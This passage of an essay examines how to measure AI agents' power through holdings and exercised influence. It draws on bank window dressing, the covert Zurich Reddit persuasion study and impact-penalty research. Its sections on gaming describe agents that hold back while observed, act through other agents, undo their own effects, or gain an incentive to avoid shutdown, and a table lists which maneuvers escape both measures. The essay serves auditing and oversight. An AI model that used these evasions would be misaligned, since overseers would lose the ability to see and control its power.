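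OpenAI uses the scale in its reports on people who misuse its models. One campaign, which it named "Tech and Tariffs", involved a network of probably fake accounts that falsely claimed, among other things, that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI placed it in Category One because it was active on one platform and showed no evidence of breakout. A related operation from China tried to stir up opposition to data centers in the United States, and OpenAI found no meaningful breakout beyond the operation's own activity. The work that goes into a campaign does not raise its grade. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how the operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and had it polish their internal work reports.

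These grades come from a company assessing campaigns that used its own product, so a low grade is convenient for it. "No evidence of breakout" is also weak evidence that none occurred, unless the investigators were likely to notice one. They probably would have noticed one in public posts, but probably not in private contact.

The scale works least well for private contact. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits only campaigns that need to go viral. As an example of a campaign it misses, the paper gives a commercial operation that Anthropic found in 2025, in which fake personas run with Claude promoted political narratives for paying clients. Anthropic said at the time that such cases needed measures based on relationships and community membership.

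OpenAI's most recent published case may test this. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. An expert body doesn't need a large audience to have influence. If one privately won over three officials at a ministry, it could change a policy while its public posts stayed in Category One.

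### Counting changed minds on Reddit

The Reddit forum r/changemyview comes unusually close to recording influence itself. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the AI, assigned to posts at random. The generic version was given only the post. The personalized version was also given another model's guesses, based on the poster's history, about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The third version was a model trained on replies that had won deltas.

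| Who wrote the reply | Share of replies that won a delta | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on past winners | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Humans | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The personalized version did better than 99% of regular human users. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all from 2024, so current models could well do better.

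The human and AI rates aren't directly comparable, however. The human rate covers every direct reply to a post, including hasty ones, and counts a reply as successful if any delta was awarded in the discussion beneath it. The AI system wrote 16 drafts each time and posted the one that another model judged best. The researchers also excluded 583 of their 1,061 posts because somebody later deleted them. If those posters were harder to persuade, excluding them overstates the AI's success rate. Even if none of them had been persuaded, the AI's average would be 6.6%, still more than double the human rate, assuming the three groups were about equal in size.

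A delta also doesn't show that the poster would have kept the old opinion without that reply. A post may attract 30 direct replies. If each has a 2.7% chance of a delta, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.973³⁰ ≈ 56%.

Many of the people the AI persuaded would therefore have given someone else a delta anyway. Dahl's M, the difference the AI's reply made to a poster's chance of changing their mind, could be well under 17 points. The researchers could have measured it by having the AI reply to only a random half of the posts and comparing how many posters in each half awarded a delta to anyone.

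The AI accounts also collected over 10,000 karma for their comments. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments, and Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* reports 34 accounts. The average of about 300 karma per account wouldn't have drawn an auditor's attention to any of them, but the deltas would have.

The forum's members had not agreed to take part, and its rules ban undisclosed AI comments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the personas the accounts adopted included a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", and Sarah Gilbert of Cornell argued that it had damaged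 the forum because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

The false identities also complicate the measurement. A poster may have changed their mind because of the argument or because they believed a rape survivor was making it, and a delta doesn't show which.

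The university at first defended the project, saying the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee and that the lead researcher had received a formal warning. According to 404 Media, Reddit's chief legal officer wrote in a post on the forum that the company was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the research team. The researchers apologized and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The preliminary summary still circulates, but nobody can check it against the records.

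*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) is a newer experiment with a control group, which the Zurich study lacked. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to use an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, or the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

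The success of the secret AI in Zurich is consistent with this, because it argued openly and only its identity was hidden. People on r/changemyview had asked for arguments, which makes their situation closer to Kalla's open conversation. Kalla concludes that experiments which assign people to a persuasive conversation probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't make anyone have one.

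The quiet chatbot had better access to people, with eight weeks to make its case. Its chances to do so depended on how often its users brought up economic policy, which a count of users would not measure.

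## How can each measure be gamed, and does the other catch it?

If a firm measures an agent's power to decide how closely to supervise it, someone may have a reason to *game* the measure, which means changing the result without changing the agent's power.

An AI agent may game a measure without intending to deceive anyone if its training rewarded low readings. Its operator may game one to make the agent look weak and avoid an inspection, or to make it look strong and attract customers. A reading can also stop matching an agent's power when nobody is trying to change it. For instance, Moltbook's total of registered accounts doesn't fall when agents go quiet, perhaps only because registrations are usually counted that way.

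An accidental distortion in a measure usually stays fixed once an auditor corrects it, but people who game a measure will look for a way around the corrected version. An auditor often can't tell from the reading alone whether a distortion is accidental or deliberate. Researchers who study banks have found a rough way to tell the two apart.

### Banks at the end of the year

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, began scoring large banks by how much their failure could damage the world's financial system. A bank's score is its average share of the business of the world's largest banks:

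score = Σ wₖ × (xₖ / Xₖ),

where xₖ is the bank's amount of business of kind k, Xₖ is the total for all the banks in the sample, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. A bank with 3% of everything scores 300 basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank that scores 130 or more must hold extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The extra is 1% of its risk-weighted assets (riskier assets count for more) for scores from 130 to 229, 1.5% from 230 to 329, and more above that.

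Until 2021, ten of the score's twelve indicators, with nearly 87% of the weight, measured amounts outstanding on the last day of a bank's financial year. A bank that scores 240 for most of the year but 220 on December 31 therefore gets the lower surcharge. With risk-weighted assets of €500 billion, it needs €2.5 billion less capital, even if it returns to its usual size in January. Bankers and regulators call this *window dressing*.

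Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, studied 166 banks in the European Union from late 2014 to early 2020. They used quarterly reports to supervisors to estimate each bank's score at other times of the year. The banks that the rule classed as systemically important lowered their scores by nearly 20 points on average at year-end, and some by more than 70. Without the dip, three more banks would have joined the list and ten would have moved into a higher band in at least one year. Those 13 banks needed about €31 billion less capital a year as a result. The real dip is probably larger, because many banks also shrink at the end of March, June and September, the dates used for comparison.

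A year-end dip can have causes other than gaming. Garcia and colleagues list taxes and deposit insurance contributions among the possible ones, and an older explanation is that banks' customers like to hold cash at the end of the year. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, used the boundaries between bands to separate gaming from these other causes. A bank close to a boundary can save a lot of capital with a small cut, while a bank in the middle of a band would need a much larger cut to save any. Their data covered 70 of the largest banks from 2010 to 2022, starting well before the surcharges took effect in 2016.

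Before the surcharges, banks near a boundary cut their derivatives contracts at year-end by roughly as much as other banks did. Afterwards, the banks near a boundary cut significantly more. From this difference, Naylor and colleagues estimate that the rule caused about half of the year-end fall in derivatives, or some €30 trillion. (That is the *notional* amount, the face value used to calculate payments, so far less money was at stake.) The other half may include accidental distortion, but also gaming of other rules that use the same date.

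The IIF (2024), a trade group for the financial industry, told the Basel Committee that its reform plans did not rest on robust evidence of window dressing. That objection seems wrong for derivatives but has more force for repos, which are short-term loans secured by securities. Naylor and colleagues cite estimates that repo volumes at EU banks fall by about 12.5% just before the end of a quarter and by 25% at year-end, but their own evidence linking the fall to the surcharge rule is weaker.

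The other two ingredients of the score were flows, namely the payments a bank handled over the year and the securities it helped to sell. Suppose a bank does a fifth less of everything on the last 5 of 250 working days. Its year-end stocks fall by 20%, but its annual volumes fall by only 0.4%. Garcia and colleagues therefore regard the flows as less prone to window dressing. A flow measure would have caught the banks, but flows made up only about 13% of the score.

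### Why averaging helps

An average of a stock over the whole period gives much the same protection. If a bank holds €1,000 billion for 355 days and €800 billion for the last ten, its reading on December 31 is €800 billion, but its daily average is

(355 × 1,000 + 10 × 800) / 365 ≈ €995 billion.

To get the average down to €800 billion, the bank would have to be about that size for most of the year, and then the lower reading would be correct.

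Some evidence suggests that using averages reduces gaming in practice. Garcia and colleagues cite a 1992 study of American banks, which found that much of the window dressing of capital ratios disappeared once regulators relied more on quarterly averages. Naylor and colleagues cite a comparison between EU banks, which could calculate one important ratio from their positions on the last day of the quarter, and banks in some other countries, which had to use daily averages. The EU banks pulled back from the repo market significantly more at quarter-end.

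Regulators are now moving the same way. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) called window dressing unacceptable and proposed changes to the scoring, and the Basel Committee (2026) finalized its amendments in October. In March 2026, the US Federal Reserve proposed that the most important banks report daily averages for holdings they can easily trade, such as derivatives, and monthly values for holdings that are harder to adjust or more expensive to count. It proposed no change for flows. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalize the rules on December 1.

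Banks can game monthly values to some extent if they know the reading dates. A bank that shrinks from €1,000 billion to €800 billion only for the December reading averages €983 billion over twelve readings. If it shrinks for all twelve, it averages €800 billion, even though it was larger on almost all other days.

SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, a response from financial trade groups, argues that daily values would overstate banks' derivatives, because contracts build up between the rounds in which banks cancel offsetting ones. This is a fair complaint about notional amounts, which add such contracts together even though much of their risk cancels. But a monthly reading taken just after each round would bring back the old problem on a smaller scale.

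Averaging an AI agent's budget is easy, since software can read the balance every minute, but an average hides short peaks. An agent with authority over $30 million on one day in November, and over nothing on the other 29, has a daily average of $1 million for the month, and one day may be long enough to empty an account. An auditor should therefore record an agent's highest holding as well as its average.

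Sharp thresholds make this gaming worse. The ECB (2023) cites jumps in capital requirements as a possible motive for window dressing. The Federal Reserve has observed that banks' scores cluster just below the top of a band, especially at year-end, and it proposed narrower bands. If a firm reviewed every agent with a budget of $1 million or more, many agents would probably soon have budgets just under that amount.

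### Buying influence and buying followers

A bank that shrinks in December usually wants its business back in January, so an average exposes it. Spending money on something that lasts is harder to detect. Suppose the purchasing agent has $2 million on November 28 and pays $1.9 million for first claim on a factory's output over the next five years. An auditor finds $100,000 on November 30, but the agent may well have more power than before, because it can now decide which of the factory's other customers have to wait.

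The November average is still close to $2 million, but the averages for later months are not, even though the claim on the factory lasts for five years. A flow measure would show a $1.9 million purchase in November and the effects on other customers only as they happen. The remedy is to list what the money bought, valued at its purchase price if nobody has a better figure. This works for contracts but not for a supplier's gratitude, which has no price and isn't recorded in any ledger.

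The purchase may also be ordinary. If the firm needed the factory's parts, the low cash reading is an unintended distortion, but an auditor would get the same reading from an agent that had deliberately timed the purchase to come before the count.

Fake accounts inflate a stock measure such as follower count. Suppose an agent has 1,000 real followers, 2% of whom share a typical post, and its operator adds 9,000 fake ones. The follower count rises tenfold while shares stay at 20, so the share rate drops from 2% to 0.2%. A flow measure catches this easily, unless the operator makes the fake accounts share posts too. Then both measures rise, and the auditor has to count only effects on people outside the fake network, roughly as Nimmo's scale for influence campaigns does.

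Inflated numbers can also become partly true, because fake followers can make an account look popular enough that real people follow it.

### Undoing one's own effects

Flow measures have problems too, including offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own effects. A penalty based on inaction can reward this. In a conveyor-belt simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns 50 points for lifting a vase off the belt, but loses points at every step for any difference from the world in which it never acted. The vase breaks in that world, so the agent keeps losing points while the vase is intact.

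If the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain, an agent that leaves the vase in safety ends with 50 − 15 = 35 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks after three steps, the difference disappears and the agent ends with 50 − 3 = 47. In the simulations, agents trained with several penalties of this kind did put the vase back. The fault lay in the designers' penalty, since the agents had learned to do what scored highest under it.

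Krakovna and colleagues' fix is the stepwise baseline, which penalizes each action only once. After lifting the vase, the agent has already been penalized, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. With this baseline, the agent left the vase safe under every penalty they tested.

The fix has a cost, because it also removes the reason to undo harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the new rule, the agent pays for the broken vase at the moment it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door behind it. (If the penalty covers changes in either direction, closing the door costs extra, because that changes the vase's fate again.)

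Lindner and colleagues suggest that offsetting is desirable when it concerns the means to a task, such as an open door, and undesirable when it concerns the result, such as a rescued vase. That seems right, but someone has to tell the agent which changes are which. They also consider a proposal from later work by Krakovna and others, which permits all offsetting but rewards the agent in every state where the task is complete. They have three objections:

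- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage.
- Many tasks have no finished state.
- An agent that goes on earning after the task is done has a reason to avoid being switched off.

They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved.

*Low impact agency* (2023) discusses measuring effects over a fixed window of time as a compromise. An agent can lower its score by undoing recent effects within the window, but not by undoing older ones. The argument is that short-term tidying is often useful, while reversing an old change can do severe harm because people have since made decisions that depend on it. For example, if an agent set up a shared calendar in January, nobody would want it to delete the calendar in June to lower its score.

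An auditor who only measures influence has an easier job than a designer who has to reward or punish it. The auditor can report two totals, one in which opposite effects cancel and one in which they don't. Measuring resources also helps, because an inventory that lists the agent's access to the belt doesn't change with what the agent does to the vase.

### Delay beyond the measured period

A measure that counts effects only within a time window misses any that arrive later. Giving later effects less weight instead of cutting them off leaves a similar gap. In Krakovna and colleagues' formula, a lasting effect that begins k steps after the action has γᵏ times the weight of one that begins at once, where γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, the penalty for an action that breaks something 300 steps later would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰) of the penalty for one that breaks it at once.

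Most late effects at a real firm are probably innocent. For example, a contract signed in November may change what the factory produces in April. But an operator could choose a reporting period that ends before the effects appear, so fixing the dates in advance is safer.

A measure of the resources an agent holds catches a delayed effect only if the agent still holds what will produce it. For example, an inventory of its accounts and standing orders would show a payment scheduled for next March, but not a persuasive message it sent to a manager last week, even if the manager won't act on the message until the next budget.

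### Acting through others

An agent that asks another agent to place an order has no order in its own log and may have no spending authority in its account. When applied to each agent separately, both measures give it a zero and credit the agent that placed the order.

Agents are often supposed to act through someone else. The reviewing agent, for example, affects contracts only through the procurement manager. This is gaming only when an agent or its operator does it to change who gets the credit. An operator can also use an agent as the intermediary. If the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh ordered or approved the post, anyone relying on a log of the agent's public actions would credit the agent with a decision that was partly a person's.

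Measuring the agents as a group solves part of the problem. If agent A has no budget, agent B has $50,000, and B does whatever A requests, the group's total is $50,000 and an order counts as the group's effect no matter which agent placed it. To separate A's influence from B's, the auditor could withhold a random half of A's requests and see how many of those orders B places anyway. Neither method works for intermediaries the auditor doesn't know about, including people outside the firm.

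### Restraint while observed

An agent that can tell when someone is checking may exert less influence during the check. The measure of its influence is then accurate for that period but a poor guide to others.

It can also mislead an auditor who treats a year without unauthorized payments as strong evidence that the agent can't make them. If an agent able to make such payments would never do so while observed, a year of observation without any is no evidence either way.

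As with banks at quarter-end, an auditor can detect restraint by comparing days when the agent has reason to expect a check with days when it doesn't. A difference may mean that the agent held back, that the operator gave it more cautious instructions for the audit, or that the test environment happened to offer fewer opportunities than the real job. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the agent may assume that someone is always watching. The firm may then be safe for as long as the agent believes this, but the log still doesn't show what the agent would do if it thought no one was watching.

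A stock measure is most useful when an agent holds back during a check. An agent with permission to move $80,000 has that permission during the check and after it, whether or not it uses it, so holding back can't lower the reading. However, an inventory won't show whether the agent would ever move the money.

### Checking the books

Auditors have an old method for catching errors in records of money, which is to count the stock twice and compare the change with the recorded flows:

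closing stock = opening stock + inflows − outflows − losses.

This is an *accounting identity*, meaning that it must hold if the records are complete and correct. Its flows are movements of resources, such as income and spending, not influence exercised.

Suppose an agent has 500 computing credits on November 1 and 400 on November 30. It received none during the month, and its log records spending of 30. If the log were complete, the agent would have 470 credits left, so 70 are unaccounted for.

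A gap between the count of credits and the log can have many innocent explanations. The credits may have expired, the provider may have charged a fee that the log doesn't cover, or someone may have miscounted. The agent may also have used the credits for work that it didn't record, or moved them to another account. The gap doesn't show which of these happened, but the auditor can now ask a specific question that they wouldn't have known to ask from the count or the log alone.

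If both counts are right, at least 70 credits left without a record. More may have left, because the gap is the difference between unrecorded outflows and unrecorded inflows. If the agent also received 40 credits that nobody logged, 110 left without a record. For the same reason, the records can be incomplete even when the gap is zero, because an unrecorded inflow of 50 would cancel out an unrecorded outflow of 50.

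The choice of dates also matters. If a bank shrinks every December, the identity can balance from one December 31 to the next because both counts are low. If we apply it to the last week of December and then to the first week of January, it balances only with a large outflow followed by a similar inflow, and the bank would have to explain both.

The identity works for things that an agent no longer has after giving them away, such as money and credits. It also works for permissions, if the firm logs every grant and removal. It fails for information, since an agent that copies a password to another agent still has it. The identity also can't detect well-documented purchases of lasting influence. When the purchasing agent pays $1.9 million for its claim on the factory, its cash falls by that amount and the log shows a matching payment, so the books balance.

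### Which maneuvers escape both measures?

The table's entries hold if the auditor counts each agent's own holdings and effects. "Too low" and "too high" mean lower or higher than the reading would have been without the maneuver.

| Maneuver | Stock measure | Flow measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shrinking holdings just before a count | Too low on the day, nearly right as a daily average | Almost unchanged |
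| Buying lasting influence just before a count | Too low, unless the inventory lists what the money bought | Shows the purchase but not the later influence |
| Adding fake accounts | Too high | Unchanged if it counts only effects on outsiders, otherwise too high |
| Undoing one's own effects | Unchanged | Too low if opposite effects cancel |
| Delaying effects beyond the period | Shows the means only while the agent still holds them | Too low |
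| Acting through others | Too low if the others hold the means | Too low if the others get the credit |
| Restraint while observed | Unchanged | Too low |
| Leaving spending out of the log | Correct, and the identity shows a gap | Too low |

Acting through others escapes both measures most completely, because neither the means nor the effects appear under the agent's name. Lasting influence escapes both if the resource inventory leaves it out and the agent hasn't used it yet. A delayed effect escapes both once it no longer depends on anything the agent holds, such as a message already sent that a manager will act on next year. Fake accounts can make the agent look more powerful than it is on both measures, if the influence measure counts what they do for each other.

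## Do the two together say more than either alone?

Most maneuvers that distort one measure leave the other almost unchanged, so an auditor who uses both will catch distortions that either alone would miss. Using both also helps when nobody is manipulating the measures, because a mismatch between the resources an agent holds and the influence it has exercised needs an explanation.

| | Low influence exercised | High influence exercised |
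| --- | --- | --- |
| **High holdings** | Unused power, poor conversion, means that don't suit the task, or holdings that don't work in practice | An agent that has means and gets results, perhaps for unrelated reasons |
| **Low holdings** | Little power, or power that neither measure picks up | Persuasion, access borrowed from others, holdings already spent or hidden, or credit for things that would have happened anyway |

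In November the purchasing agent had high holdings and low influence, and the reviewing agent had the reverse. The possible explanations call for different tests. A small order would test whether the $2 million can be spent at all. Giving the same budget to a more skilled agent would test which of Baldwin's two explanations is right. Randomly withholding the reviewing agent's messages would test whether its influence is real.

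An agent can score high on both measures even if its influence doesn't come from its holdings. Suppose an agent has a large budget and also writes persuasive emails to the head of sales. A firm that freezes the budget, expecting the agent's influence to fall, may find that the influence stays the same. The freeze therefore tests how much of the influence depended on money.

Low readings on both are reassuring only if the auditor has ruled out the maneuvers that escape both measures, especially acting through others.

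The table also depends on where the auditor draws the line between high and low. In Project Deal every agent started with $100, so any line would have put them all in the same row. It's better to report the two numbers and use the table only to decide what to check next.

### What does the influence cost?

Two agents can score the same on both measures and still differ greatly in power. Suppose each changed ten supplier choices last year and each has $100,000 left. The first spent $200 on computing to write its messages, or $20 per changed choice. The second spent $50,000 on discounts to win people over, or $5,000 per changed choice. At those prices, the first could afford 5,000 more changes and the second could afford 20.

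Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, argued for counting such costs. He was responding to Dahl and others who measured power by the changes that A can cause in B's behavior. He thought an adequate measure also needs two costs: what A gives up to acquire or use the power, which he called the *cost* of A's power, and what B loses by refusing, which he called the *strength* of that power.

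The cost is what connects a stock measure to a flow measure. If the price of an effect stays constant,

further effects an agent can afford = usable holdings ÷ cost per effect.

This number requires both readings, because the holdings come from the inventory and the cost per effect comes from a log that records spending as well as results. The cost per effect rarely stays constant, though. An agent will usually have changed the easiest decisions already, and the first agent in the example would run out of suppliers to argue about long before it ran out of money. The estimate also applies only to the kind of decision in the log, so a cost of $20 for changing a supplier can't be used to estimate the cost of changing the firm's chief executive.

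Strength is harder to measure from the agent's own records. If the purchasing agent threatens to cancel a $400,000 order, the supplier seems to have $400,000 at stake. But if the supplier can sell the same goods elsewhere for $390,000, refusing costs it only $10,000. A new customer in the supplier's market would therefore weaken the agent's power without changing the agent's account or log.

Harsanyi used a measure from game theory for cases in which each side can apply pressure separately. That measure would suit a supplier that can also halt the firm's production by stopping deliveries.

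### Does using power use it up?

To interpret low holdings alongside high influence, an auditor needs to know how using power changes it. James March's 1966 essay on power compared several families of models that differ on this. Using power reduces it in *depletion* models and increases it in *conditioning* models, because people come to believe in it. In *activation* models, power has an effect only when its holder chooses to use it.

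| Model | Holdings it seems to fit | What to expect when comparing agents at the end of a period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depletion | Money, computing credits, favors owed | Agents that changed more have less left |
| Conditioning | Reputation, trust | Agents that changed more hold more |
| Activation | Permissions, votes | No fixed relationship |

With money, low holdings and high influence may only mean that the agent has spent its budget. Suppose two agents start the month with $100,000 each. One exercises influence by spending $80,000, and the other spends nothing and exercises none. On the last day the first agent has $20,000 and the second has $100,000, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders even though they started with equal funds. Measuring holdings at both the start and the end of the month makes the equal start visible, and the accounting identity shows whether the logged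 transactions account for the drop.

Information doesn't fit any of these models neatly. Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, point out that using information doesn't consume it, but that handing it over is irreversible, because the other person then has it too. An agent that tells a manager about a hidden delivery charge can't trade on that knowledge with her again, but an inventory of what the agent knows would show no loss, because it still knows about the charge.

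Samuel and Zelditch were mainly interested in power that rests on rewards and penalties. Once people expect a threat to be carried out, they comply without hearing it. As such a relationship settles down, the same resources produce more compliance, while open demands, threats and penalties become rarer. Samuel and Zelditch present this as an intuition that a theory of power should explain, not as a measured result. The suppliers who learned to include delivery charges responded to the reviewing agent in much the same way. An agent with wide permissions that reached this point would score high on holdings and low on influence when its power was greatest.

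A weakness of March's activation models for auditing is that they can make a prediction impossible to disprove. If someone predicts that a well-funded agent will get its way and it doesn't, they can always reply that it had the power but didn't activate it. That reply is useful only if there is separate evidence about activation, such as an order to act that the agent received and followed.

An encyclopedia entry, *Interpersonal Power*, credits March with showing that treating every kind of power as a single process is unproductive. This gives an auditor a reason to list money, reputation and permissions separately. A single total would combine resources that shrink, grow or stay the same when used.

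### How much does a second measure add?

Statistics gives a general answer for the case in which nobody is gaming the readings. Call the stock reading X, the flow reading Y and the agent's true power P, and scale each to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose X and Y each have a correlation of ρ with P, and a correlation of r with each other. Since both are equally good, the best way to combine them (using a weighted sum) is a plain average. That average has a variance of (1 + r)/2 and a covariance of ρ with P, so the share of the variation in power that it explains is

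ρ² ÷ [(1 + r)/2] = 2ρ² / (1 + r).

With ρ = 0.5, either measure alone explains 0.5² = 25% of the variation. The gain from adding the other depends on r.

| Correlation between the two measures (r) | Share of the variation in power that both explain together |
| --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 62.5% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 36% |
| 0.7 | 29% |
| 1 | 25% |

The less the two measures agree, the more we learn from using both. A second measure adds nothing if it always agrees with the first, but unrelated measures each provide information that the other lacks. A negative correlation is even better, and one might arise if agents spend down their money as they exercise influence.

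All this assumes that both measures are equally good. Low agreement can also mean that one of them is poor. Suppose the stock measure correlates with power at 0.5, the flow measure at only 0.1, and the two with each other at 0.2. The best weighted combination then explains 25% of the variance in power, the same as the stock measure alone. A plain average explains only 15%, so an auditor who weighted the two equally would do worse than one who used the stock measure alone. On Twitter, followers and retweets had a rank correlation of 0.11 among the most-followed 1% of accounts. That could mean the two counts complement each other well, or that one of them is nearly useless for those accounts.

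Nobody can tell which from r alone, and nobody can calculate ρ, because an AI agent's power can't be observed directly. The 2026 simulations of formal measures could compare exercised with potential influence only because their environments were small enough to calculate both. For agents at work, the nearest substitute would be to run staged tests and use the results in place of P. The formula is therefore most useful for showing that we should hope for two measures that are each decent and fail for different reasons.

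### Why gaming can undo the gain

The correlations describe a whole population of agents, but an operator who wants to hide one agent needs to change only that agent's scores. Suppose a firm scores holdings and influence in standard deviations above normal and inspects any agent whose average is more than 1. An agent that scores 2 on both would be inspected. Just before the count, its operator moves most of its budget to another account. Its holdings score falls to −1, its average drops to 0.5, and the firm doesn't inspect it. If the firm had looked only at influence, it would have caught the agent. Adding holdings made the result worse because the low holdings score offset the high influence score in the average.

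The share of variation explained would barely change if a few very powerful agents looked ordinary on both measures. Among 1,000 agents with ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.4, if five agents with power 3 standard deviations above average looked ordinary on both, the share explained would fall only from about 36% to about 33%. The combined score would still be a statistical improvement on either measure alone, even though it missed the five agents that mattered most.

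### Either alarm or both?

A firm can set an alarm on each measure instead of averaging the two, and inspect an agent either when at least one alarm goes off or only when both do. Suppose each alarm misses 20% of the agents the firm ought to inspect and goes off for 10% of the agents it doesn't need to inspect. If the errors are independent, the two rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Powerful agents missed | Harmless agents flagged |
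| --- | --- | --- |
| One measure only | 20% | 10% |
| Act if either alarm goes off | 4% | 19% |
| Act only if both go off | 36% | 1% |

The "either" rule misses an agent only if both alarms fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The "both" rule misses an agent if at least one alarm fails, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. However, the "either" rule raises more false alarms, because one mistaken alarm is enough to trigger it, while the "both" rule requires two.

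Some of this only trades one error for another, which a firm could also do with one measure by moving its threshold. The size of that trade can be estimated if the readings of harmless and powerful agents follow bell curves of equal width. If the firm loosened the threshold until the measure flagged 19% of harmless agents, it would miss about 11% of powerful ones, compared with 4% under the "either" rule. If the firm tightened it until the measure flagged only 1% of harmless agents, it would miss about 58% of powerful ones, compared with 36% under the "both" rule. The second measure therefore helps, but by less than the table suggests.

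Powerful agents are probably rare, which makes false alarms matter more. In a firm with 1,000 agents, of which 20 deserve an inspection, the "either" rule flags about 205 agents, 19 of them correctly. The "both" rule flags about 23, 13 of them correctly. Inspecting 205 agents is practical if each inspection takes ten minutes, but not if it means shutting the agent off for a week.

Independence is a strong assumption, since some agents are hard to measure in every way. If φ is the correlation between the two kinds of miss and m is the miss rate of each alarm, both alarms fail together with probability

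m² + φm(1 − m).

When each measure misses 20% of powerful agents (m = 20%), the "either" rule misses 4% if the misses are independent and 12% if they are correlated at φ = 0.5. If the misses coincide completely, the rule misses 20%, the same as one measure alone. An operator who routes an agent's actions through another agent makes the misses more likely to coincide, because this lowers both readings at once.

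In other respects, the "either" rule is harder to game, because an agent or its operator has to lower both measurements to escape it, rather than just the easier one. An agent that holds back while observed would escape the "both" rule and keep all its permissions. A sensible compromise is to let either alarm trigger a quick check, such as a person reading the log, and to reserve drastic steps for agents that set off both alarms or fail the check. An agent with permission to empty a bank account is an exception, because evidence of its influence would come only after the money was gone.

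### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union uses a rule of the "both" kind for large technology companies. Its Digital Markets Act, which became law in 2022, puts special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets thresholds for size and for users:

- The company has had at least €7.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and it offers the same service in at least three member countries.
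- The service has had at least 45 million monthly users and at least 10,000 business users a year in the EU, in each of the last three years.

These tests only roughly match holdings and influence. Market value is a stock of wealth, but turnover is a flow of money. The number of monthly users shows how many people a service reaches, not what it gets them to do. Still, the presumption requires both wealth and reach.

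A rule that requires both will miss cases, and the law allows for that by leaving hard cases to human judgment. The European Commission can designate a company that falls short of the thresholds if it makes the case for doing so, and a company that meets them can argue that it isn't a gatekeeper. In 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not gateways despite their user numbers. In 2024 it designated iPadOS, the system that runs Apple's tablets, which had somewhat fewer ordinary users than required but about eleven times the required number of business users.

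The law also forbids companies to split up a service to get below the thresholds. This precaution makes sense because a company can escape the rule by not meeting just one of its tests.

If a firm had copied this design for its AI agents and supervised only those with both a large budget and a record of changed decisions, it would have left the purchasing agent and the reviewing agent unsupervised in November. The firm would need a similar power to make exceptions.

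### Permissions granted and permissions used

Companies that rent computing from cloud providers routinely compare what an account can do with what it has done. Each account has a list of permissions, such as reading a file store or deleting a database, and the provider logs the account's actions. Security tools check the permissions against the log. If an account has used 14 of its 200 permissions, the tool reports the other 186 and suggests removing them.

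Amazon's tool flags permissions that an account hasn't used within a period the customer chooses, 90 days by default. Google's tool also looks at about 90 days of use, but it predicts which unused permissions the account will probably need and leaves those in place. Microsoft used to summarize the comparison between granted and used permissions as a "permission creep index" from 0 to 100, in a product it retired in October 2025. In 2023 Microsoft reported that accounts used only about 1% of the permissions they had been given. Microsoft was selling a product to address this problem at the time, but even if the true figure were several times higher, most permissions would still go unused.

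Here the two lists are clearly more informative together than either is alone. Neither the list of permissions nor the log shows by itself which permissions the account could do without. Subtracting one from the other works because both lists are in the same unit, which is rarely true of holdings and influence. A firm can then remove 186 permissions without settling how powerful the account is.

But using a permission isn't the same as exercising influence. An account that deletes one test file and one that deletes a million customer records have both used the permission to delete. Reading a file also counts as a use, though it changes nothing. The comparison therefore measures how much of its access an account has used, but not what effect that use had.

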